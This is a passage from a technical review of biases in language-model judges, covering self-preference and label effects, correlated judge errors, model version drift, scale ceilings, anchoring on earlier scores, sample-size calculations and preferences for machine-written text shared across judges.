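A judge may be able to identify its own text without being told who wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) call this self-recognition and tested whether it leads to self-preference. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and the other by a person or another model. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the models saw only one summary at a time, all three did worse, and only GPT-4 still did clearly better than chance.

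The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both were over 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models without this training, because the researchers changed the judge's ability themselves.

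Panickssery and colleagues tested two of the other possible explanations. A model might recognise its summaries because they are better, but the judges didn't generally prefer summaries from the trained models to those from the original ones. Training of any kind might also change a model's preferences, so the researchers trained further copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or vowel counts. These copies showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference.

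But training also made the models more confident in their answers, and the researchers measured both recognition and preference by that confidence. If a model already leaned towards its own summaries on both questions, greater confidence alone could raise both measures. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and without extra training. They asked nine judges whether they had written each response, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for the responses each judge recognised as its own and those it didn't.

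| Benchmark | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Judges were more generous to the responses they recognised on all three benchmarks, although the difference on IFEval was small enough to be due to chance. On LiveCodeBench, they scored their own unrecognised responses more harshly than responses from unrelated models. Self-preference was also stronger in pairwise comparisons than when judges scored one response at a time, which fits the same explanation because recognition should be easier with two texts to compare.

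Causation could also run the other way, because a judge might be more likely to identify a response as its own if it rates that response highly. Recognition is hard to separate from familiarity. A response typical of a model is probably both predictable to it and easy for it to recognise, and neither study varied one while holding the other constant.

### Changing only the author's name

If a judge favours its own text because it can tell who wrote it, naming the author should have a similar effect. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labelling summaries with their correct sources or swapping the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own on one of the two sets of news articles. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for them on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

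Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, ran a larger test with Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. He used four texts that he had written and never put online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an answer to an exam question and part of a popular book. Each judge scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Sergey or Chen. Each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, which gave 10,944 scores.

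Before collecting the data, Popov registered these hypotheses:

- Texts labelled with an LLM's name score lower than those with a neutral filename or the name Sergey.
- Each judge scores its own family's label higher than its rivals' labels.
- Each judge scores rivals' labels lower than a neutral filename.
- Texts labelled Chen score lower than those with a neutral filename or the name Sergey.

The next table gives each label's average effect compared with the neutral filename, worked out from the differences that Popov reports.

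| Judge | Own family | Rival LLMs | Sergey | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Only Argon scored texts with its own family's label above those with its rivals' labels, by 0.05 points. Sol and Sonnet scored their own slightly lower. Sol and Argon gave lower scores to texts with an LLM's name, as Popov predicted. Sonnet scored those texts the same as texts labelled Sergey, and appeared to favor them only because it gave low scores to texts without a name. Sonnet and Argon scored texts labelled Chen about 0.05 points below those labelled Sergey, and Sol scored the two alike.

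The effects on individual texts were much larger than these averages. Labeling a text with Claude's name instead of a rival's lowered Sonnet's score by 0.56 points for the book extract and 0.49 for the chess overview, but raised it by 0.75 for the exam answer. An auditor who had tested only one of these texts could have reported either strong self-preference or a strong bias against Claude, depending on the text.

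The effect of Claude's name also depended on how the judge received the file. The service Popov used removes filenames, so he put them in the prompt. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, Claude's name raised Sonnet's score by 0.69 points in this original setup. The name had almost no effect when Sonnet received the text through a different Claude tool, and it lowered the score by 0.28 points when Sonnet opened an uploaded file.

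### Separating the name from the text

An experiment with human-written texts can't show whether a judge favours its own writing. In a second study, Popov had models from the same three developers write texts on 30 topics, 90 texts in all. He added the name Catherine and a label for a second version, and each judge scored every text 12 times under all eight filenames. This makes it possible to measure the effects of the text and the name separately:

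| Judge | Own family's text, neutral filename | Own label compared with rivals' labels, on own family's text | LLM names compared with human names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

The results for the neutral filename are judge-by-source interactions. Sol and Argon favoured their own family's texts, and this effect was much larger than the effect of the name. Sonnet scored its own family's texts lower than predicted on 25 of the 30 topics.

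Hiding the author's name would therefore remove only a small part of the favouritism by Sol and Argon. The study doesn't show which features of the texts they respond to, and it can't rule out that they recognise their own family's writing. Popov had no outside measure of quality, so the apparent favouritism may also reflect different standards for good writing. With only three judges, one judge's unusual reaction to a single rival's texts would also shift the estimates for the other two.

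Popov also calculated how much of the variation due to labels was the same for every text. It was 64% for Sol, 63% for Argon and 18% for Sonnet. For a judge like Sonnet, an auditor can't correct the scores by subtracting one average label effect, because most of the effect depends on the text.

### A model that scored its own text too low

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, found another case in which a model didn't favour its own text. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 answers to survey questions, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. For example, an answer meant as a 2 might describe a frustrating purchase. The same model then read each answer and estimated the rating. Its estimates averaged 0.23 points below the intended ratings.

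Most of this difference did not depend on who wrote the text. GPT-4o rated the same answers 0.15 points too low, so only about 0.08 points could be specific to Claude rating itself. When Claude rated answers that a person had written, eight of its nine wrong ratings were also too low. Vera Pichardo suggests that the settings for writing allowed more vivid language, while the settings for rating led to cautious readings.

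The ratings measured how positive an answer was, not how well it was written, so they aren't evidence that the model underrates the quality of its own writing. An auditor needs a second judge even when a model seems to score its own text harshly. Without GPT-4o's ratings, the whole 0.23-point difference would have looked like the model's bias against its own text.

### When is a feature part of quality?

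An experiment can identify the feature behind an effect without showing that the judge is biased. Like the cause of DIF in an exam question, the feature may be a secondary part of the construct, which the score should reflect, rather than a nuisance. For an LLM judge, this depends on the wording of the rubric.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an example in which a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the objects around the user, and then gave a list. GPT-3.5 gave a list straight away. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The explanation is irrelevant if the criterion is whether the answer contains a list of blue items, but it is part of quality if the criterion is whether the assistant is open about its limits. A judge told only to pick the better answer has to choose the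 criterion itself.

The size of the bias depends on whether the rubric counts openness about limits. Suppose a judge scores its own answers 0.5 points above equally correct answers from other models, and an experiment shows that 0.3 of those points come from explanations of an answer's limits. If the rubric counts such openness, the auditor should match answers on it as well as on correctness, which leaves a bias of 0.2 points. If the rubric doesn't count it, the bias is the full 0.5 points, and an auditor who controlled for the explanations would wrongly conclude that the judge was nearly fair.

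A rubric can also specify whether a feature should raise or lower the score. Pombal and colleagues used grading instructions for HealthBench that give "Is overly verbose" as an example of a fault. Under that criterion, the judge should assess length, and it clearly makes an error if it gives its own long-winded answers extra credit.

Predictability is a harder case because a rubric might well ask for clear writing, which tends to be easier for any model to predict. No sensible rubric, though, would ask for text that is easy for one particular model to predict. An auditor can partly separate these two kinds of predictability by measuring the perplexity of each response under several unrelated models. A response that is predictable to all of them may simply be clear or conventional. If a response is much more predictable to the judge than to the others, extra credit for that added predictability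 is construct-irrelevant under almost any rubric.

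## Which statistical assumptions fail when the raters are language models?

The formulas for agreement, DIF and rater effects rest on assumptions about human examiners, for instance that two examiners make mistakes independently, or that an examiner marks in much the same way from one month to the next. Several of these assumptions fail for LLM judges. Some failures only make a result look more certain than it is, but others can create a judge-by-source interaction where there is no favouritism, or hide one that reflects real favouritism.

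### Judges make the same mistakes

Rater models assume that once they have accounted for a response's quality and each judge's severity, the judges' remaining errors are unrelated. Specialists call this local independence. If it holds, averaging over more judges quickly reduces the error. If the errors of *n* judges instead have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average is only as precise as that of

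    n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of .5 therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli scored their answers on 1,000 items against the majority view of 100 people for each item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and groups of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The same calculation for human annotators gave an effective number of 5.8.

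Some items are hard for every judge, which makes errors correlate even if the judges have nothing else in common. Kohli found that the panel's majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. A rough adjustment for item difficulty accounted for only 7% of that gap.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a collection in which one response is known to be better:

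| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 63% | .18 | 3.75 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | .42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | .56 | 1.41 |
| Six strong models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | .19 | 3.83 |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors, even though they came from three different companies. Choosing judges from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The errors of strong and small models had a correlation of only .07, which is why the mixed panel had the highest effective number. However, the mixed panel's majority was right less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% vs. 93.3%).

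Correlated errors matter most when an analyst counts every vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges preferred the better responses. The difference was significant in 79% of the draws when they treated the 1,000 votes as the observations, but in only 52% when they treated the 100 pairs as the observations. Averaging the judges' votes for each pair before testing corrects this overcounting, but it can't add the information that independent votes would have provided. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to better judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

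Shared errors also inflate the estimated reliability of a panel that serves as a reference score, because the Spearman-Brown formula treats everything that two raters have in common as true quality. If GPT-5 and Gemini make some of the same errors, the reliability of 0.79 calculated earlier for the two-model panel of Yang and colleagues is too high, and more of a true quality gap remains after matching than that figure implies.

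### Repeated calls don't add raters

An auditor can easily ask one judge to score the same text a hundred times, and all hundred scores come from one rater. Averaging them reduces random variation but not the judge's severity, favouritism or misunderstandings, which are the same in every score.

In Sunkavalli's essay audit, repeated scores for the same Portuguese essay typically had a standard deviation of about 43 points on the 1,000-point scale, and Amazon's Nova Lite scored 148 points below the human reference on average. Averaging 100 calls per essay would shrink the typical random error to about 4 points, but Nova Lite's scores would still be 148 points too low on average.

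Much of the random variation came from the temperature setting, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7 and then repeated part of the audit at 0. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, so a judge's consistency depends partly on its settings. Even at 0.7, nine of the 12 judges needed only one call to reach a consistency of .80, and the other three needed two.

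The judges' scores were more consistent than accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters (3.54 points compared with 1.88 on one set).

Human scores helped more than repeats did. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it from the scores of other essays, which reduced the average judge's typical error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. Correcting for severity doesn't remove a judge's disagreements with people about particular essays.

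Training the same model again doesn't produce an independent rater. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in their random seed. Adding the second copy to a panel raised the effective number of judges by just 0.11.

In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland set out to test whether a same-family advantage exceeds the random variation between repeated calls. This standard is sensible for scoring a single response but too lenient for a leaderboard, because averaging over many responses reduces random variation but not a constant bonus.

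### The judge changes between versions

Comparing scores over time requires an instrument that stays the same. Human examiners drift too, but a provider can replace an LLM judge overnight. Sunkavalli compared the average scores of five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
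| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. One Sonnet update raised the scores and the next lowered them sharply, so an auditor can't extrapolate from earlier updates. All the models ran on one hosting service, and some of each shift may come from that service's software.

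If an evaluator scored source A's responses with Sonnet 4.5 and source B's with Sonnet 4.6, A would appear 133 points better on a scale like this one, even if the two sources were equally good.

Sunkavalli tested a simple check for such changes. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of anchor essays, has the old and new versions score all of them, and runs a paired t-test on the differences. In simulations based on the collected scores, the test with 20 anchor essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time and raised false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The differences between versions had a standard deviation of at least 47 points across essays, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors with 20 anchors, where the standard error is at least 47 / √20 = 10.5 points.

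An evaluator can also use anchors to correct the scores. Calibrating both Sonnet versions on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, although a single correction would typically still be off by 6.6 points.

An audit for favouritism needs anchors from several sources, including models from the judge's own family. Student essays alone can show whether the judge's severity has changed, but not whether the bonus it gives text from those models has changed. That bonus is a difference between two groups of anchors, so estimating its change as precisely as a change in severity takes about twice as many anchors in each group.

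The anchors should also come from the same task and rubric. Some judges' severity relative to human raters differed considerably between the Portuguese and English essays, in one case by 0.84 standard deviations. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations on the same essays.

### A few model families are not a sample of all judges

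Generalizability theory and mixed-effects models often treat the judges in a study as a random sample from a larger population, which allows conclusions about judges outside the study. But researchers don't choose LLM judges at random. They choose models that are well known, cheap or available, so a study of a handful of model families supports conclusions only about those families.

Anand's estimate of the reliability limit for a single judge depended on which judges the analysis included. The limit was below the usual standard of 0.8 on all four benchmarks with all nine judges, but above 0.8 on three of them with only the six current-generation judges.

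More prompts can't make up for a small number of families. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from only four families, with lifts of 7.6, 3.4, 8.4 and 7.6 points. If the families were a random sample, the standard error of the average lift would be 1.13 points. With four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, from about 3.1 to 10.4 points. The published interval, from 5.3 to 8.4, is much narrower. The wider interval is also approximate, because the four lifts partly depend on each other and the researchers did not pick the families at random.

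It is safer to treat the judges as fixed, report a result for each one, and check whether the overall conclusion holds when any one model family is left out.

### Scores can't go above the maximum

The additive equation assumes that a lenient judge can add the same amount to every score, but scores can't exceed the scale's maximum. For example, two sources might have true quality scores of 4.8 and 3.8 on a five-point scale. One judge scores them correctly, and the other adds 0.5 points to every score, regardless of source.

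| Judge | Source A | Source B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Adds 0.5 points to everything | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

Source A can gain only 0.2 points before reaching the maximum. The lenient judge therefore seems to treat A 0.3 points worse than B, an interaction of −0.3 that comes entirely from the scale's upper limit. If the lenient judge belonged to B's family, an auditor would probably mistake this for family preference. If the judge belonged to A's family, the same effect could hide real favouritism.

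The top of the scale can hide some of a judge's leniency toward a source even when the source's average score is well below the maximum. If half of a source's responses deserve a 5 on a five-point scale and half deserve a 3, the average is 4.0, but leniency can't raise the scores of the half that already deserve a 5. An auditor should therefore check what share of each source's scores is at the top of the scale.

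Many estimates of self-preference are small enough for a ceiling effect to matter. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companionship, calculates how much higher a judge scores its own developer's models than other judges do, then subtracts the same figure for models unrelated to any judge. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.1 gave other OpenAI models an advantage of 0.17 points in English and 0.26 in Chinese. If the OpenAI models were closer to the maximum than the unrelated ones, this advantage would look too small for a lenient judge and could look too large for a severe one.

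Judges can also differ in how they use the bottom of a scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions. Its second judge rarely gave a 0, which raised the average score in the control conversations from 0.29 to 1.21. Because the benchmark compares each model's scores with its control conversations, the effects shrank, and those for both Claude models became negative. The two judges still ranked the tested models almost identically. The scale's lower limit probably explains the change only partly, because the second judge also seems to have applied a clause in the rubric too broadly. An auditor who looked only at the differences from the control scores could mistake the negative effects for a reaction to Claude.

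The many-facet Rasch model already allows for the limits of a scale. A Tobit model treats a score at the maximum as "at least this high" and estimates where it would have been without a limit. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a Tobit model for surveys about AI risks, and its estimates were larger than the ordinary ones in a study where the treatment pushed many more answers to the maximum. This correction makes sense for a judge only if some responses that score 5 are better than others. If the rubric defines 5 as "no errors", there is nothing above it to estimate.

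An auditor can also calculate the interaction in points and in log odds. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did this for a double difference in accuracy, and the effect remained positive on every scale. But if nearly all of one source's responses get a 5, no statistical model can recover the missing information. The auditor then needs harder prompts, a longer scale or pairwise comparisons.

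### Other information in the prompt changes the score

Rater models treat each score as a reaction to the response alone, but a judge's prompt often contains other material, such as scores from an earlier round of revision.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier score affects eight judges. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, either with no extra information or with a prompt that described the text as a revision and included the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from the range below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the added information. Average scores fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their pass rates fell by 14 and 22 percentage points,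 respectively.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the attempt number changed too. In a closer look at a few cases, adding the whole note mattered much more than whether the score in it was low or moderate. For one combination of judge and task, Kapetanovic and colleagues also told the judge to disregard the note or to reason step by step, but neither instruction reduced the effect.

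This could look like favouritism in a system that sends weak responses back for revision. If source B's responses go back more often than source A's, the judge's prompts for B will contain more low scores, and the judge may give B less credit for text of the same quality. Subtracting a constant won't always correct this, because context can also change the spread of scores, as it did when Guerra and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt.

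LLM judges have an advantage over human raters here, because people remember the last essay they marked. An auditor can start a new conversation for every score, use the same prompt each time, and leave out earlier scores and attempt numbers.

### How many prompts would it take to find a five-point bonus?

Suppose judge A passes 5 percentage points more of its own responses than their quality and its severity predict. To find this bonus, an auditor has judge A and an unrelated judge mark two responses to each prompt, one by A and one by an unrelated model. For each response, the auditor subtracts the unrelated judge's verdict from judge A's (pass = 1, fail = 0). The difference for the unrelated model's response is then subtracted from the difference for A's own. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of prompts is about

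    n = 7.85 × variance / bonus²

If the judges disagree on 30% of responses, each difference has a variance of about 0.30, and the final figure has a variance of about 0.60 across prompts. To detect a bonus of 5 points, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.60 / 0.05² ≈ 1,900 prompts, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With 100 prompts, the smallest bonus they could reliably detect would be about 22 points.

A design with more judgments per prompt needs fewer prompts. The interval that Awuni and colleagues report for the Llama family's lift implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between prompts, so about 110 prompts are enough to detect a five-point lift. But each prompt required 48 judgments, and counting reversals as draws also lowered the variation between prompts.

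Human labels are more expensive. If human verdicts replace the unrelated judge's and disagree with judge A's on 20% of responses, the variance is about 0.40, so the auditor needs about 1,260 prompts with two labels each, or roughly 2,500 labels. With 25 labels per source, the auditor could reliably detect only a bonus of about 35 points or more.

Studies of real judgments can also be too small to detect an interaction. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared human and LLM-assisted peer reviews of the same papers. The LLM-assisted reviews gave higher ratings, and the gap was 0.096 points larger for papers written with an LLM's help (p = .058). If that test was two-sided, the standard error was about 0.05, and the study could reliably detect only interactions of about 0.14 points or more.

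A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a judge is fair. To show that, an auditor should decide in advance the largest bonus that would be harmless, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. This is called an equivalence test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used one with a margin of 0.09 rating points in an audit of demographic bias.

### Using a small number of human labels

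A few human labels can still improve a comparison between sources. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, which combines many judge scores with a small labelled sample. In its simplest form, the estimate for one source is

    judge's average over all responses
      − average of (judge's score − human score) over labelled responses

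If a judge gives a source's responses an average score of 4.2 but scores the human-labelled ones 0.3 points higher than people do, the corrected average is 3.9. The auditor has to calculate the correction separately for each source, because a single correction would remove the judge's general leniency but not its bias toward particular sources.

In Arawjo's simulations, which cover samples of fewer than 100 items, significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk is highest when the judge agrees almost perfectly with people. One likely reason is that a judge with little random error also has small standard errors, so even a slight bias becomes statistically significant. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels, which is the minimum for the calculation to work. An auditor needs far more labels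 to measure a small bonus.

Thousands of extra judge scores make a source's corrected average more precise, but they don't help an audit measure favouritism, because only human-labelled responses show how the judge's scores differ from people's.

### Responses to the same prompt are not separate evidence

A judge's errors on responses to the same prompt can be correlated, like its errors on several tests of one program. The formula for the effective number of judges applies here too. If 200 prompts have ten responses each, and the judge's errors within each prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 responses count as 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 540 independent ones.

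Auditors should therefore calculate one figure for each prompt and resample whole prompts when they estimate uncertainty. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with their 20 tasks, although they had 185,271 valid scores. The same applies to human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares LLM judges with workers' ratings, draws its labelled samples in whole groups of ratings from the same task.

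Every judge should also score the same prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the effect of race on hiring scores seemed to depend on how the instructions were worded. This difference came from comparing different sets of applications, and it disappeared when the analysis used only applications scored under both wordings.

### Testing many judges and sources

An audit of 12 judges and 12 sources covers 144 judge-source pairs, so an auditor should expect about seven false alarms at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.035% here. The auditor would then need about 2.5 times as many prompts to detect the same bonus in any single pair.

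A less strict alternative is to shuffle the data many times, record the largest effect each time, and accept only effects in the original data that exceed nearly all of those maximums. This accounts for the tests being related. Sunkavalli used it for the version changes and the leaderboard comparison.

The shuffling has to leave quality and severity intact. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, studied this problem in audits of how models treat people with combined identities, such as caste and religion. Two separate effects can add up to a larger difference from the average than either produces alone, as a source's quality and a judge's leniency can in the additive equation. Many such audits report that larger difference as a special effect of the combination.

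Rahul and colleagues created 150 datasets with 738 combinations each and no interactions. The common criterion, tested by shuffling the identity labels, produced an average of 66.1 false findings per dataset. Shuffling the labels removes the separate effects along with any interaction, so the test doesn't isolate interactions. Their alternative fits an additive model, then shuffles only what the model leaves unexplained. It produced an average of 0.09 false findings per dataset. When the researchers added real interactions, the alternative found 84% of them, while the common criterion found 32% even with a corrected test.

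An auditor can apply the same approach to judges and sources by fitting the additive equation and shuffling the residuals, keeping those from the same prompt together. Limited scales remain a problem. When Rahul and colleagues rounded answers to a questionnaire scale, their method produced at least one false finding in 20% of the datasets, four times its target rate, because the rounding created small interactions.

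## Can these methods detect a preference that all the judges share?

Comparing judges can't reveal a preference that they all have to the same degree. If every judge gives extra credit to prose that sounds like a language model, that credit will look like higher quality in agreement statistics, rater models and comparisons between judges. To find such a preference, an auditor needs evidence from outside the panel, such as human ratings, a correctness check or an experiment that changes only the style.

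### Why a shared bonus cancels

Suppose every judge adds the same amount *c* to machine-written texts. In the additive equation, judge *j*'s expected scores are then

    machine-written text = μ + Q(machine) + L(j) + c
    human-written text   = μ + Q(human) + L(j)

Subtracting another judge's score for the same text cancels *c* and leaves only the difference in leniency. The gap between the scores of machine-written and human-written texts is the same for every judge, so the interaction is zero. The auditor can recover only the sum Q(machine) + *c* from the scores, and the equation's estimate of quality is that sum.

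In this invented example, three judges score two texts by people and two by an LLM, and *c* is one point:

| Text | True quality | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Human-written 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Machine-written 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Machine-written 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1, the judges are equally severe, and every DRF term is zero. An invariance test that groups scores by judge would also show no differences. A rater model would estimate that the machine-written texts are one point better. Even a comparison with perfectly fair human ratings could look reassuring, because the judges' scores correlate with true quality at .89.

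If the three bonuses were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points, the auditor could detect that the judges differ by a few tenths of a point, but not that they score a full point too high on average.

A bonus that all the judges give does little harm in a ranking of models that write in the same style, because every model receives it. It matters when some sources write more machine-like text than others, for example when only some students write their essays with an LLM's help, or when a developer trains a model to write more plainly.

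Human ratings help only partly, because people may have a preference of their own. Let *d* be the true quality advantage of machine-written texts and *h* the extra credit that people give them. Then

    judges' gap − people's gap = (d + c) − (d + h) = c − h

Suppose the judges score machine-written texts 1.0 point higher than human-written ones, and people score them 0.4 points higher. The difference *c* − *h* is 0.6, but very different explanations fit these numbers equally well:

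| True advantage of machine-written texts (*d*) | Judges' bonus (*c*) | People's bonus (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Hiring more people of the same kind makes the human ratings more reliable, but it doesn't help to choose among these rows.

### DIF is always relative

Testing specialists have the same problem with exam questions. In *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, Bechger and Maris (2015) argue that test data can determine a question's difficulty only relative to other questions. They therefore define differential item functioning (DIF) for pairs of questions, as a difference between groups in the two questions' relative difficulty.

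Suppose an LLM judge's log odds of passing a text are 0.5 higher for machine-written texts than for human-written ones on accuracy and completeness, and 1.0 higher on clarity. The machine-written texts may be better by 0.5 on all three criteria, with the judge favouring them on clarity. They may be better by 1.0, with the judge marking them too harshly on accuracy and completeness. Or the two groups may be equally good, with the judge favouring the machine-written texts on all three criteria. From these data we can tell only that machine-written texts gain 0.5 more on clarity than on the other two criteria.

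To say which criterion is biased, the auditor must assume that at least one is fair. Testing specialists call such a criterion an anchor, and usually choose anchors with statistical tests or rules of thumb. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to align the two groups' scales. The method favours an alignment in which a few questions have a lot of DIF and the rest have almost none.

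This is reasonable for an exam in which most questions are fair, but it would give the wrong result with raters who share a preference. Suppose three judges score machine-written texts 1.0 point higher than human-written ones and a human panel scores them 0.4 points higher, as in the earlier comparison of judges with people. The most unequal alignment treats the three judges as fair and the human panel as biased against machine-written texts by 0.6 points. Adding judges with the same preference would strengthen that conclusion. An auditor therefore has to choose the anchor for reasons that don't depend on how many raters agree with it.

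### What can judges' scores rank without a reference?

In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked whether an evaluator with unlimited judge scores but no correct labels could at least rank the sources correctly. The answer depends on the number of score levels.

With two levels, such as pass and fail, the order is recoverable under fairly mild assumptions. If a share π of a source's responses is good, and the judge passes good responses at a rate *t* and bad ones at a rate *f*, then

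    pass rate = f + (t − f) × π

As long as *t* is larger than *f* and both rates are the same for every source, a source with a higher pass rate has a larger share of good responses. The evaluator can rank the sources without knowing *t* or *f*, but can't calculate the true share of good responses without them. Vossler and colleagues prove that one such judge is enough for this ranking. If judges may treat their own responses differently, the evaluator needs at least two judges and four sources.

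With three or more levels, the order is not recoverable in general. Here is an invented example with 100 responses per source:

| Source | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 2.05 |

If the judge makes no mistakes, B is slightly better. But suppose it gives a 1 to a quarter of the responses that deserve a 2, and scores the rest correctly. Then 80 of A's responses deserve a 2 and 20 deserve a 3, for a true average of 2.20. For B, 35 deserve a 1, 20 deserve a 2 and 45 deserve a 3, for a true average of 2.10. A is then better, and the judge's scores are consistent with either case. Some rankings remain clear, such as when one source scores far higher than another.

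Even the result for two levels assumes that the judge has the same error rates for all sources, and a shared preference violates that assumption. Suppose all judges pass 90% of good human-written responses and 10% of bad ones, but 95% and 30% of machine-written ones. If 60% of the human-written responses are good, their pass rate is 58%. If only 50% of the machine-written ones are good, their pass rate is 62.5%, so every judge on the panel would rank the worse source first.

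Vossler and colleagues don't let a judge score its own model family, but this doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share. They also use a Bayesian model that lets the evaluator allow error rates to vary between sources and see how much the ranking changes. This can show how large a shared preference would have to be to change the ranking, but the evaluator has to get a plausible range for its size from somewhere else.

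### Do LLMs share a preference for machine-written text?

The best-known experiment on this question is by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*. They collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop and had two LLMs describe the same products from a list of their features. They then showed LLMs, including those two, pairs of human and LLM descriptions in both orders and asked which product to choose. Research assistants did a similar task without knowing who had written the texts. A later version, published in PNAS in 2025, used five models as both writers and judges and included film summaries.

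Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the later data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. All five models chose the product with GPT-4's description over the one with the human description, in 77% to 95% of cases. People chose it in 36%.

Both descriptions were of the same product, so if they were equally informative, an impartial chooser would pick each about half the time. Relative to that even split, the models favoured GPT-4's descriptions by 27 to 45 percentage points, and people favoured the human ones by about 14. The figure for people is approximate because those in the 2024 version could also say they had no preference. The gap between models and people, *c* − *h*, is 41 to 59 points, which overstates the models' preference because *h* is negative.

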